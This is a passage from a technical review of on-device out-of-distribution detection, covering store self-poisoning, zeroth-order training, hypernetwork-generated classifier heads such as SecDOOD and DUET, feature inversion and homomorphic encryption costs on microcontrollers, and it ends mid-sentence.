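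The order in which unfamiliar images arrive also matters. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the FPR95 for house numbers was 8% when they arrived first. It was 18% to 19% when other kinds had already filled the queue, still much better than the 52% without OODD. A device that meets many kinds of unfamiliar input over several years might therefore benefit less than a short test suggests.

Memory is a problem mainly because of the fixed dictionary. Yang and colleagues keep half the training examples in it. For CIFAR-10, that is 25,000 vectors of 512 features, or 51 MB, while the queue has only 128 entries and takes 0.26 MB. For the full ImageNet, the dictionary takes about 5.2 GB and the queue 17 MB. In this form, OODD fits on a phone or robot board for small tasks, but not on a microcontroller.

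A smaller version could drop the dictionary and combine the queue with the energy score. On CIFAR-100, this combination raised far-OOD AUROC from 79.8% to 87.7%, about 70% of the gain seen with the nearest-neighbor score. On the other three datasets, the gain was one point or less. The CIFAR-100 queue, with 512 entries, would take about 0.26 MB with 8-bit features. That fits on the STM32N6 but not in a typical microcontroller's 128 KB. Shrinking each feature vector to 64 numbers would cut the queue to 33 KB, but Yang and colleagues didn't test a version that small.

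### How a store poisons itself

A store of suspected OOD inputs can fill with normal ones. If no OOD inputs arrive, a detector that must store something will store the most unusual normal inputs. Similar normal inputs then look suspicious too, so the detector stores more of them.

Balachandran describes this loop with a simple model. If a share $\rho$ of the store is wrong, the next addition is wrong with probability $a + b\rho$. For $b$ below 1, the share settles at

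$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

With $a = 0.045$, the store ends up 9% wrong if $b = 0.5$ but 90% wrong if $b = 0.95$, which is about the measured value. In streams where OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the entries in the "OOD" store were normal. The detector's AUROC was on average 16 points lower than if it had been left unchanged, and 11 points lower in a repeat with fresh random seeds.

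Balachandran cites OODD as an example of this type of detector, but the loop should be weaker in OODD as published. Yang and colleagues' method chooses what to store by comparing inputs with the fixed training dictionary, so wrong entries in the queue don't make further wrong entries more likely. The queue can still fill with unusual normal inputs when few OOD inputs arrive. A device maker should therefore test OODD on long recordings of ordinary use, in which OOD inputs are as rare as they will be for customers.

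Balachandran's remedy also compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of normal examples and stores only candidates with strong evidence of being OOD. This kept wrong entries to 11% or less. The remedy prevents harm but doesn't improve the detector's ability to separate OOD inputs from normal ones, because the repaired detector still ranks inputs by its original score and so has exactly the same AUROC as the frozen detector.

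### Training with forward passes alone

Changing the weights could improve the features themselves. Zeroth-order optimization estimates how the loss $L$ depends on the weights $w$ by nudging all of them in a random direction $u$, then in the opposite direction:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(w+\varepsilon u)-L(w-\varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}\,u$$

The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along $u$. Suppose a network has two weights and the true gradient is (3, 1). Along $u = (1, -1)$, the loss rises at a rate of $3 - 1 = 2$, so the estimate is (2, −2), which has the wrong sign for the second weight. Along $u = (1, 1)$, the rate is 4 and the estimate is (4, 4). The two estimates average to (3, 1), the true gradient.

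Memory use stays near that of inference because the device can discard each layer's activations as usual. It saves the 4-byte seed of its random number generator and regenerates $u$ when needed, so it doesn't have to store $u$ itself. In the ten-layer example, training this way would take about 219 KB, compared with 1,040 KB for backpropagation.

The price is noise. If every entry of $u$ is 1 or −1, and the device averages over $q$ directions for a network with $d$ trained weights, the typical error relative to the length of the true gradient is

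$$\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{q}}$$

A head with 512 features and ten classes has 5,130 weights and biases. If the gradient is estimated from one direction, the error in the estimate is about 72 times as long as the gradient itself. With 1,024 directions, the error is still about twice as long, and each training step takes over a thousand forward passes. Training can still work because errors from successive steps partly cancel.

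Generating random numbers can also take a long time, since every trained weight needs one for each direction. In *Perturbation-efficient Zeroth-order Optimization for Hardware-friendly On-device Training*, Tan, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that a small Arm processor needed 11.9 seconds to generate them for one layer of a large language model, while a programmable chip can run that layer in about 2 milliseconds. A small head needs only a few thousand random bits if each random number is either 1 or −1.

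### How accurate is it compared with backpropagation?

Sugiura and Matsutani (2025, *ElasticZO*) compared zeroth-order training, backpropagation, and a hybrid that uses backpropagation only in the last layers. They adapted a small network to handwritten digits rotated by 45 degrees and trained a larger one from scratch to recognize 3D shapes. The table gives accuracy.

| Training method | Rotated digits, 32-bit | Rotated digits, 8-bit | 3D shapes |
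| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 46.6% | 60.3% | – |
| Zeroth-order only | 74.7% | 64.4% | 32.1% |
| Hybrid, last layer | 86.2% | 88.0% | 70.4% |
| Hybrid, last two layers | 91.6% | 91.8% | 73.5% |
| Backpropagation | 93.9% | 95.2% | 71.6% |

Zeroth-order training alone recovered more than half of the lost accuracy with 32-bit numbers but little with 8-bit ones, and it largely failed on the 3D shapes. The hybrids came much closer to the accuracy of full backpropagation. Their advantage may come mostly from ordinary backpropagation in the last layers, but Sugiura and Matsutani don't report results for training only those layers with the early ones frozen, which would test this.

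They calculate that training the digit network on a batch of 32 images needs 5.2 MB with backpropagation and 2.6 MB with zeroth-order training. This understates the saving because it counts every activation as staying in memory throughout, which zeroth-order training doesn't require.

Because zeroth-order training uses less memory than backpropagation, a device with a fixed amount of memory can train a larger model. Katti, Sifaou and colleagues calculated in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) that the language model can be at least twice as large. For very long inputs, the factor rises to 25, or about 5 if backpropagation uses checkpointing.

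On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 82.0% accuracy with zeroth-order training and 12.5 GB of memory, while a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 78.2% with backpropagation and 24.0 GB. The larger model was probably better before any training, so this doesn't show that zeroth-order training works better on the same model. Katti and colleagues ran the tests on a data-center graphics card, and zeroth-order training took longer to converge than backpropagation.

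### Training on the STM32N6

QScheduler, by Domingues do Amaral and colleagues, is the most relevant test on a microcontroller. It starts with eight random directions per step and doubles that number whenever accuracy stops improving. The table shows results from a simulation in which they trained the last layer of ResNet-18 to classify satellite images.

| Directions per step | Forward passes per step | Accuracy, 32-bit | Accuracy, 8-bit |
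| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 75.5% | 28.7% |
| 64 | 65 | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 90.9% | 86.1% |
| QScheduler | 9 to 1,025 | 90.5% | 86.2% |

With 8-bit weights, the smallest possible change to a weight is one integer step, which makes the estimates coarser. QScheduler matches the best fixed setting, so an engineer doesn't have to find that setting by trial and error.

The team trained the last layer of MobileNetV2 on the STM32N6 itself, using 2,000 photographs. QScheduler performed about as well as the fixed settings that used many directions. The team has not yet measured running time or energy, and it gives no backpropagation result for comparison, either on the chip or in simulation.

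For the last layer, the device doesn't need an estimate at all. As with GradNorm, the exact gradient has a simple closed form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = h_i\,(p_j-y_j)$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. After one forward pass, the ordinary processor can compute this from the features and probabilities with about 5,000 multiplications. That is formally the first step of backpropagation, but it needs no backward operation on the neural processing unit. Zeroth-order training would be more useful for earlier layers, but those have far more weights and therefore noisier estimates.

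All these training experiments used labeled examples, which a device in the field rarely has. Some methods adapt without labels by bringing the network's internal statistics back toward those of the training data. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reports that such a correction beat a zeroth-order method on a long stream of corrupted ImageNet photographs, by 3.7 points with 3-bit networks and 1.2 points with 6-bit ones. It used one forward pass instead of two. The test measured classification, not OOD detection. A correction that makes a foggy photograph of a dog resemble the training data might do the same to a photograph of an unknown animal, which would make the animal harder to detect as OOD.

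### What a device can't learn without labels

A device can often detect that its inputs have changed. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a check that compares the average and spread of the first layer's activations with their recent values. Fog and an unknown kind of object can both trigger this check, but the detector should learn to accept foggy views of known objects and continue to flag the unknown object.

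Balachandran proves that no algorithm can remove this ambiguity in general. For example, a detector that may flag at most 10% of normal inputs might receive 1,000 inputs, of which 145 look unusual. All 1,000 could be normal, with the surroundings having changed. Alternatively, 50 could be OOD and look exactly like the 95 strangest normal inputs. The device receives the same data in both cases, so it must behave the same way.

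To respect its limit in the first world, it can flag only 100 of the 145. In the second world, it will then catch on average no more than 100/145, or 69%, of the OOD inputs. With a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ and an OOD share $\pi$, the ceiling is

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

This is a worst case, and OOD inputs that look clearly different from all normal ones are easier to catch. Balachandran's label-free method for resetting the threshold allows for OOD inputs in the stream. It kept false alarms at 4.2% on average, under the 10% limit, and in the median case it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with labels.

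Extra information can resolve the ambiguity. A wearable could adapt during a short setup session while the user sits still and confirms that the sensor is in place. A factory camera could adapt after a worker has checked a sample of flagged parts. A server with labeled data could send the device new parameters. Between such checks, the device should limit how far its threshold can move and keep the original detector for comparison. If the adapted detector starts accepting many inputs that the original flags, the device should request help before adapting further.

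## How can a cloud server tailor a detector to a device?

A server can do the training and send the device finished weights, so the device runs only forward passes. In the most ambitious version, the server runs a hypernetwork, a network that uses a few of the device's features to generate weights for the device's classifier head. SecDOOD applies this idea to OOD detection. A head generated from an OOD input may adapt to the input it should reject, though this risk is untested.

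When the server does the training, the device needs only enough memory for inference and the incoming weights. The server also has labeled data and time to test the detector. But the device uses bandwidth, has to wait for replies and may reveal private data. The server must also be trustworthy, because whoever controls the weights can make the detector accept any input.

### Four ways to divide the work

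Most simply, the server trains a new version from time to time and sends it to every device. The update can be small. In *DAT* (2026), a system that looks for accidents in camera footage, the cloud fine-tunes low-rank (LoRA) adapters and sends out only those. Its "edge" is a server with a 32 GB graphics card, so the results may not carry over to small devices. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) uses an OOD detector, ODIN, to help decide when an update is due. ODIN's pixel shift needs a backward pass, so a small device would need a different score.

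A device can also handle ordinary inputs itself and upload only the difficult ones. *MemoVAD* (2026), which looks for unusual events in video, contacts the cloud only for hard or novel samples. The survey *From Models to Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which the cloud labels the uploaded samples, trains on them and sends back a lightweight update. Both depend on the device recognizing that an input is difficult. If the small model confidently misclassifies an unknown object, the server never receives it. False alarms also use up bandwidth. At the rate in the earlier camera example, 1.5 false alarms per second, uploading 0.14 MB for each adds up to about 18 GB a day.

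In split inference, the device runs the first layers and sends their activations to the server, which runs the rest. This helps when the network is too large for the device, but every input then needs the connection. Splitting also doesn't always save bandwidth. In the ten-layer example, the activations between two layers take 16 KB at 8 bits per value, while a 32 × 32-pixel color photograph takes only 3 KB. Attackers can also inject malicious data into the exchange between device and server to cause misclassifications that are hard to notice. The tampering detector in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) reached an AUROC of up to 90%, with weaker results under heavy noise.

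With parameter generation, the device uploads features from one or more inputs, and the server returns weights fitted to them.

| Arrangement | Device sends | Server sends | Without a connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic updates | Nothing, or selected examples | New weights, occasionally | The device keeps its old model |
| Difficult inputs | Inputs it is unsure about | Answers | The hardest inputs get no second opinion |
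| Split network | Activations for every input | Answers | The device has no answer |
| Generated parameters | Features from some inputs | Weights for the head | The device keeps its last head |

Periodic updates and generated parameters suit devices that must react quickly or work offline, because the device computes every answer itself. A nearby server can shorten the wait in the other two arrangements. *Where Should Models Run?* (2026) describes placing such servers at mobile base stations, but a vehicle outside coverage can't reach them either.

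Old weights can still cause problems. *SCaLRec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, warns that outdated cloud output may be reasonable by itself but harmful when combined with fresh data on the device. A head generated for a camera in daylight could have this effect at night.

### How a hypernetwork produces weights

Ordinary training finds one set of weights for the head. A hypernetwork produces a different set for each feature vector $u$ it receives. In its simplest form it is a single linear layer whose outputs are the head's weights and biases, collected in a list $\Theta$:

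$$\Theta = A\,u + c$$

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, cat and dog. The head has four weights and two biases, so the hypernetwork has six outputs. It needs 12 weights in $A$ and 6 numbers in $c$. To keep the arithmetic short, let four of the outputs always be zero and the other two both equal

$$m = 3 - 0.4\,u_1 - 0.4\,u_2$$

The head's logits for an input with features $(h_1, h_2)$ are then $m\,h_1$ for cat and $m\,h_2$ for dog.

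A camera behind clear glass photographs a cat and gets the features (4, 1). The hypernetwork returns $m = 1$, and the logits are 4 and 1. When the camera is behind tinted glass, a photo of the same cat gives weaker features, (2, 0.5). The table shows the energy score of this second photo with each head. The device flags inputs that score below 3.

| Photograph | Head generated from | $m$ | Logits | Energy score |
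| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat, clear glass | Cat, clear glass | 1 | 4, 1 | 4.05 |
| Cat, tinted glass | Cat, clear glass | 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2.20 |
| Cat, tinted glass | Cat, tinted glass | 2 | 4, 1 | 4.05 |

With the old head, the tinted glass causes a false alarm. The new head doubles the weights, which restores the original score without the device computing a gradient.

Real hypernetworks are much larger than the heads they produce. With $F$ features and $C$ classes, a one-layer hypernetwork has $C(F+1)^2$ parameters. For 512 features and ten classes, it needs 2.6 million parameters to generate a head with 5,130 parameters. A server can handle this easily, but the hypernetwork would take about 10 MB on the device, more than any microcontroller described so far can hold.

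### DUET: a new head for each session

*DUET* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses hypernetworks to adapt models that recommend films or recognize facial expressions. The server trains the backbone and the hypernetwork together on data from all devices. During use, the backbone stays fixed, and the device requests a new head at the start of each session.

For films, the device uploads the user's recent clicks whenever the user opens the app or refreshes the page. On the smaller of two film datasets, the clicks take 7.3 KB, or 0.25 KB if the device sends features instead, and the head takes 8 KB. For facial expressions, the device uploads the first frame of each video (0.14 MB, or 0.25 KB as features) and downloads a head of 3.1 or 5.3 MB, depending on the network. The larger head contains about half of the network's weights.

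The table gives AUROC for three recommendation models on the larger film dataset and accuracy for two MobileNetV3 networks on faces.

| Task and network | No adaptation | One hypernetwork | Several hypernetworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Films, DIN | 90.8% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Films, SASRec | 92.8% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| Films, GRU4Rec | 92.8% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Faces, large network | 77.0% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
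| Faces, small network | 67.9% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

The gains are substantial on faces but mostly small on films. SASRec gained almost nothing on the smaller film dataset. Fine-tuning on the device's own data did no better, raising DIN's AUROC by only 0.03 points on the larger film dataset.

Lv and colleagues found that a single hypernetwork gave unstable results, so they trained several and averaged their weights, favoring those that most resembled the others. The standard deviation of the small face network's accuracy fell from 2.9 to 1.4 points with five hypernetworks, but rose to 3.8 with two.

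Part of the benefit may come from the extra network on the server rather than from tailoring. A simple control would be to give each user a head generated for someone else. If accuracy stayed the same, tailoring would not explain the benefit.

Every video in the face test starts with a neutral expression, so the server always generates the head from a normal example. This matters for OOD detection because the first frame a road camera uploads may not be normal.

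### Ji and colleagues: one frame up, one layer down

*Backpropagation-Free Multi-modal On-Device Model Adaptation via Cloud-Device Collaboration* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to answering questions about short videos. The device combines the video and the question into features, then uploads 0.75 KB of features from one randomly chosen frame. The server returns a single linear layer of 379 to 584 KB, which is large mainly because there are many possible answers. On one dataset, the layer has 96 inputs and one output for each of 1,501 possible answers, for a total of about 146,000 weights and biases.

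One frame may represent a video poorly, so before generating the weights, the server passes the frame's features through a variational autoencoder to make them closer to those of the whole video. The autoencoder is trained on features from several frames per video. The table gives accuracy on three question-answering datasets.

| Method | MSRVTT-QA | MSVD-QA | TGIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training only the classifier layers | 13.6% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
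| Training the whole network | 36.7% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| Plain hypernetwork | 11.1% | 6.3% | 19.6% |
| Hypernetwork with autoencoder | 37.1% | 35.4% | 55.2% |

The full system beat ordinary training by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Ji and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, so gains this small could be due to chance. A stronger argument for the system is that it roughly matches the accuracy of full training without training on the device.

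The plain hypernetwork did worse than training only the classifier layers, which Ji and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Some of the baselines may have been badly trained, though. On a test with five possible answers, training only the classifier layers gave 3.6% accuracy, while guessing would give 20%. Even so, both this work and DUET needed extra components to get good results from a hypernetwork.

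### SecDOOD step by step

Li, Cai and colleagues designed SecDOOD to recognize human actions in video and flag unknown ones. It works as follows:

1. The server trains the hypernetwork on videos of known actions. The backbone stays fixed.
2. On the device, a copy of the backbone turns a new video into features.
3. The device selects some of the features, encrypts them and uploads them.
4. The hypernetwork generates the weights and biases of a head from these features.
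5. The server returns the head, and the device decrypts and installs it.
6. The device runs the head on its own features to classify the video and decide whether it is OOD.

The equation for the generated weights is

$$\Theta_d = H(F_T;\,\Theta_H)$$

where $F_T$ stands for the uploaded features, $H$ for the hypernetwork, $\Theta_H$ for the hypernetwork's own weights, and $\Theta_d$ for the weights and biases of the device's head. Only $\Theta_H$ changes during training. In slightly simplified notation, the training objective is

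$$\min_{\Theta_H}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim S_T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(x;\,\Theta_d)\big)\Big], \qquad \Theta_d = H(F_T;\,\Theta_H)$$

Here $S_T$ is the data from a device, $G$ is the decision between ID and OOD, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Training minimizes the average loss of the heads that the hypernetwork generates.

This formula can't train a hypernetwork as written. The decision $G$ is either 0 or 1, so a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change it, and the gradient is zero. The formula also contains no labels, and the paper doesn't specify $\mathcal{L}$.

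SecDOOD probably trains its hypernetwork with cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is small when the head gives the correct action $y$ a high probability. Its tests follow the *MultiOOD* benchmark (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which evaluates standard OOD scores on models trained with cross-entropy alone. If SecDOOD also uses cross-entropy alone, its hypernetwork learns to classify known actions without any OOD examples, and its ability to detect OOD inputs would be a by-product of classification, as in an ordinary classifier.

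Li, Cai and colleagues describe the objective as meta-learning, meaning that the hypernetwork learns to adapt to many different devices. But the experiments don't include separate devices with different normal data. Each uses a single ID dataset, and the kitchen videos all come from one person. The hypernetwork can learn from differences between videos, but these experiments don't test whether it adapts to a new camera or user.

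### One layer or two

The one-layer version of SecDOOD computes the head directly from the features, as in the cat and dog example. Li, Cai and colleagues use this version for their smaller datasets. For Kinetics-600, the largest, they add a hidden layer between the features and the head. Both versions use batch normalization to rescale values before the output.

The hidden layer has 3,584 units when the network has 129 classes and 2,048 when it has 229. For a given number of features, the size of the output layer grows with the product of units and classes, which is almost the same in both cases (about 462,000 and 469,000). The team may have chosen these widths to fit the memory of its graphics cards. If so, a network with many classes would force the server to generate its heads from a more compressed summary of the device's data.

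Neither version includes DUET's averaging or Ji and colleagues' autoencoder. SecDOOD compares its hypernetwork only with a randomly initialized, untrained one, so the experiments don't show whether a more stable design would do better.

### Which score, and how often?

The paper doesn't name the OOD score that SecDOOD computes from its generated head. It lists results for MSP, the energy score, nearest neighbor and several other scores for the trained classifiers it compares against, but each table has only one row for SecDOOD. Dong, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark code lets the user choose the score at test time, so SecDOOD could have used any of several. An engineer reproducing the results would have to look for the choice in the code that Li, Cai and colleagues released.

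The choice matters because a new head can change only the scores that use logits, such as the energy score and MSP. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores use the backbone's features, which stay the same whatever head the server sends.

The paper also does not specify how often the server generates a new head. It describes the device encrypting and uploading test samples, which suggests a new head for each video, but it calls the weights "device-specific", which suggests that the device keeps them for longer.

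If every video gets its own head, sending weights is wasteful. In the cat and dog example, the cat logit for an input that generates its own head is

$$(3 - 0.4\,h_1 - 0.4\,h_2)\,h_1$$

This is a fixed formula in the two features, which the server already has, so the server could compute the two logits and send those instead of six weights and biases. With 512 features and 25 classes, it would send 25 numbers instead of 12,825. Generating a head for each input therefore amounts to running a larger classifier partly on the server. This argument is weaker if the device classifies with features it doesn't send to the server.

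Using a new head for each video also conflicts with the paper's goal of on-device detection, which Li, Cai and colleagues define as using only the device's computing resources during prediction, to protect privacy. Their pipeline sends features to a server before the device can predict, and they list the need for a stable connection as a limitation. Requesting a head once per session, as DUET does, would largely resolve the conflict, since the device could then predict locally until the next session.

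Reusing a head creates a different problem, because each new head can shift the OOD scores, and a threshold chosen for one head may then be wrong for the next. In the tinted-glass example, doubling the weights raised the cat's energy score from 2.20 to 4.05, although that shift was useful. The server could send a new threshold with each head if it has normal examples that resemble the device's data. Otherwise the device needs a few normal examples of its own, preferably checked by a person. As with compression, the paper's two measures, AUROC and FPR95, don't reveal such a shift.

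### The backbone still has to run

Generating the head on a server does not shrink the backbone. The SecDOOD device still has to store a video backbone and run it on every input, even though Li, Cai and colleagues give the large size of modern detectors as one reason for their approach. A real device would also have to compute the optical flow that the benchmark supplies as input to the backbone.

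The head can also be too large for a microcontroller. DUET's 5.3 MB head for facial expressions wouldn't fit in the STM32N6's 4.2 MB, and SecDOOD's largest download is about 43 MB. These systems are therefore better suited to phones, robot boards and vehicles.

A smaller version of the idea could work on a microcontroller. A head for 512 features and ten classes takes about 5 KB at 8 bits per number, and the device could run it with a small quantized backbone. But the device could also train a head of that size itself if it had labels. The server's main advantage would then be that it needs no labels from the device, and a proper test should compare the server's head with one trained on the device.

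The server can also adjust the network's structure. *Forward Once for All* (2025), a recommendation system, assigns each device only part of a larger network, with matching parameters. This could reduce the work on the device, but using a different backbone for each device would mean testing the OOD detector on every backbone.

### When the head adapts to the wrong input

The adjustment that corrects for tinted glass can also make the detector miss an unknown object. Suppose the camera is behind clear glass and a truck appears. The network was trained only on cats and dogs, so the truck activates its features weakly, giving (1.5, 1). The hypernetwork can't distinguish weak features caused by tinted glass from those caused by an unfamiliar object.

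| Photograph | Head generated from | $m$ | Logits | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck, clear glass | Cat, clear glass | 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1.97 |
| Truck, clear glass | The truck itself | 2 | 3, 2 | 3.31 |
| Truck, tinted glass | Cat, tinted glass | 2 | 1.5, 1 | 1.97 |

With a threshold of 3, the device flags the truck photograph if the hypernetwork generated the head from a cat photograph taken by the same camera, but accepts it if the hypernetwork generated the head from the truck photograph itself. The hypernetwork is the same in all three rows, so the result depends on which input the device uploads.

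A trained hypernetwork might not behave like this. It could produce unusual weights for an unfamiliar input, which might make the input easier to detect. But if training uses only known classes, it does not penalize high scores for unknown ones.

None of SecDOOD's experiments isolates this effect. The trained classifiers in its comparison also have fine-tuned backbones, and the baselines without on-device training use random heads or a random hypernetwork. Overall, SecDOOD detects OOD videos about as well as the trained classifiers do. If the server generated heads from the OOD test videos, then adapting to them didn't ruin detection, though it may have made it worse. If the server generated heads only from normal videos, the experiments didn't test for this danger.

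A direct test would compare three kinds of head on the same videos with the same frozen backbone: one trained once in the cloud, one generated from videos known to be normal, and one generated from each test video. If the third detected fewer OOD videos than the second, the head would be adapting to inputs it should reject. Comparing the first two would show whether tailoring helps, provided the normal videos came from a camera or user not in the training data.

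Requesting a new head whenever the device's predictions are uncertain could make the danger worse. *Cloud-Device Collaborative Agents for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) describes IntellectReq, a recommendation system presented alongside DUET, which uses uncertainty to decide when the device needs the cloud. That saves bandwidth, but in an OOD detector, unfamiliar inputs are most likely to cause uncertainty, so the device would request a new head just when it has an OOD input to upload.

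A hypernetwork can set a detector's weights without using the input being judged. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) uses one to compute an outlier detector's weights from its settings, so an engineer can try many settings without training a detector for each one. An OOD input can't influence those weights, but they also don't adapt to the device.

The safest source for a tailored head, as for other kinds of adaptation, is a sample that a person has checked. Without one, the server could combine features from many inputs so that one strange input has little influence. It could also compare the uploaded features with its stored training features before generating the head. This would catch uploads that are far from all the training data, but it might also reject harmless uploads from a new camera.

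The server could then test each new head on stored examples before sending it. Testing a head with 512 features and ten classes on 10,000 examples takes about 51 million multiplications, which a server can finish in well under a second. Both checks would be much harder for SecDOOD's server, because it works on encrypted features and can't read the heads it generates. As a safeguard, the device can still keep the original head and flag any input that either head rejects. The truck would then trigger an alarm, but there would also be some false alarms whenever the original head no longer suits the camera.

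## Can the server do this without seeing the user's data?

SecDOOD, by Li, Cai and colleagues, uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read. A one-layer hypernetwork is simple enough to run this way, but the paper gives no running time for the server's computation. Encryption also can't stop a dishonest server from returning a head that accepts every input.

### What features reveal about an image

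Sending features instead of an image doesn't guarantee privacy. A person can't interpret the features, but a trained network can often turn them back into a picture. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, trained such networks on about 68,000 pairs of images and features, without needing the weights or design of the network that had produced the features.

The method was tested on features from five modern vision networks. CLIP, a separate model that had never been given those features, classified 79% to 81% of the recovered images the same way as the originals. Pruning some of the features before sending them gave little protection, lowering the score for finding objects in the recovered images from 65.9% to 60.2%.

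The recovered images aren't exact copies, because the method generates plausible details where the features don't determine them. A recovered face could therefore look convincing and belong to nobody. The method also needs features that keep the layout of the image, with each position describing one part of it. Many classifiers average the features over all positions just before the head, which would make them harder to invert. But Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, recovered images from several layers of networks as different as AlexNet and the object detector YOLO11, so a designer shouldn't assume that a particular network is safe.

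### One encrypted weighted sum

In homomorphic encryption, the device keeps a secret key $s$. To encrypt a number $m$, it picks a random number $a$ and a small random error $e$, and sends the pair

$$(c_0,\,c_1) = (\Delta m - a s - e,\; a)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a large constant that separates $m$ from the error. This is the basic form of BFV, the scheme that *Zeppelin* (Islam, Haider and colleagues, 2026) ran on a microcontroller. To decrypt, the device computes $c_0 + c_1 s$, which equals $\Delta m - e$, then divides by $\Delta$ and rounds.

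Suppose $s = 7$ and $\Delta = 100$, and the device has two features, 3 and 2.

| Feature | Random $a$ | Error $e$ | Encrypted pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 52 | 1 | (−65, 52) |
| 2 | 31 | −2 | (−15, 31) |

The goal is to compute the weighted sum $4\times 3 + 5\times 2 = 22$. The server multiplies the upper pair by 4 and the lower pair by 5, adds the results, and returns (−335, 363). The device computes $-335 + 363\times 7 = 2206$, divides by 100 to get 22.06, and rounds to 22. This reveals neither the features nor the answer to the server, and the device doesn't need the weights.

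Real schemes replace each number with a polynomial that has thousands of coefficients, and all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. Without those two changes, anyone could work out the key. The polynomials also let one encrypted message (a ciphertext) hold thousands of numbers, which the server can add or multiply all at once.

### Cheap and expensive operations

The errors in the example combined to 6. If they had reached 50, the device would have rounded to the wrong answer. Additions increase the error slowly, while multiplications increase it much faster.

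*MOAI* (2026) describes the resulting limit for CKKS, a scheme that works with approximate real numbers. A fresh ciphertext has a fixed number of levels and loses one at each multiplication. When none are left, decryption fails. Bootstrapping restores the levels, but it is one of the slowest steps in encrypted computing. To add numbers stored in different positions within a ciphertext, the server has to move them using an operation called rotation, which is also slow.

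Neither scheme can divide or compare directly. A server can approximate $1/x$ by starting from a guess $y$ and repeatedly replacing it with $y(2-xy)$. For $x = 4$ and a guess of 0.2, this gives 0.24 and then 0.2496, close to the true 0.25. But each round takes two multiplications in a row, so these two rounds use four levels. Comparisons need similar approximations, which is a problem for neural networks because ReLU compares every value with zero.

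Running a whole network under encryption is slow. *PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists published times of 14 seconds per image for ResNet-18 and 56 seconds for ResNet-50. A small CIFAR-10 network took 2,271 seconds on one processor thread. Another system cut the average to about 16 seconds per image by processing 512 images together, but used around 370 GB of memory. Researchers have also run whole video networks privately on two of SecDOOD's datasets. Liu, Arastehfard and colleagues (2025) report 82.4% accuracy and a running time 1.5 to 555 times shorter than earlier systems'.

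Nguyen and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by encrypting only the features and having the cloud compute only the final linear layer. Their way of arranging the numbers cut rotations by a factor of up to 85 and made the cloud's part 12 to 32 times faster than with the conventional method. Accuracy with encryption matched accuracy without it on all five datasets.

In their design, a trusted local server, such as a hospital's gateway, receives the original images, extracts the features and holds the secret key. The cloud gets only the keys it needs for computing, which can't decrypt anything. In SecDOOD, each device decrypts, so each should have its own key. If all devices shared one, someone who extracted it from one device could read every user's uploads.

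Companies already use homomorphic encryption for narrower tasks. Michigan State University's *Encrypted Machine Learning* lists caller identification and photo search at Apple, and password checks in Microsoft's Edge browser.

### What encryption costs the device

Newer microcontrollers can encrypt and decrypt quickly. On the STM32N6, Islam and colleagues encrypted 4,096 integers in 4.76 milliseconds and decrypted them in 5.38 milliseconds, using less than 500 KB of working memory. They estimate that each operation takes less than 0.4 millijoules.

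Ordinary chips are much slower. *SEAL-Embedded* (2021) reports 737 milliseconds to encrypt 2,048 numbers on a Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller processor, and 77 milliseconds on the faster Cortex-A7. The library needs between 64 and 137 KB of memory depending on its settings, roughly a quarter to a half of the 256 KB on each of the two devices. SecDOOD also requires the device to decrypt data, which the library can't do.

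Encryption makes the data much larger. The 4,096 integers take about 8 KB before encryption and 131 KB after. For uploads, the device can halve this to 66 KB by sending a short seed from which the server regenerates the random half of each pair. A ciphertext is the same size however few numbers it holds, so 512 features at 8 bits grow from 0.5 KB to 66 KB, a factor of 128. The head for 512 features and ten classes has 5,130 numbers, so it would need two full-sized ciphertexts, which take up 262 KB instead of 5 KB and about 11 milliseconds to decrypt.

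The fast microcontroller version would need changes before it could handle a hypernetwork's output. It uses whole numbers that wrap around at 65,537, but a weighted sum of 512 features can reach 8.3 million with 8-bit features and weights, so many results would be wrong. The designer would have to use coarser numbers, split the sum into parts, or choose a larger limit, which takes more memory and time.

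Hybrid homomorphic encryption reduces the device's work further. The device encrypts its data with a symmetric cipher, which takes less computation, and the server converts the result into a homomorphic ciphertext without being able to read the data (*Presto*, 2025). This helps only with the upload, since the server's reply is still a homomorphic ciphertext.

### How SecDOOD chooses what to encrypt

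Li, Cai and colleagues reduce the overhead by encrypting only half of the feature channels (the feature maps that the backbone produces). The device ranks the channels by importance, encrypts the top half and replaces the rest with zeros, so it never sends a real feature unencrypted.

The importance score is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. With $n$ channels, the score of channel $c$ is

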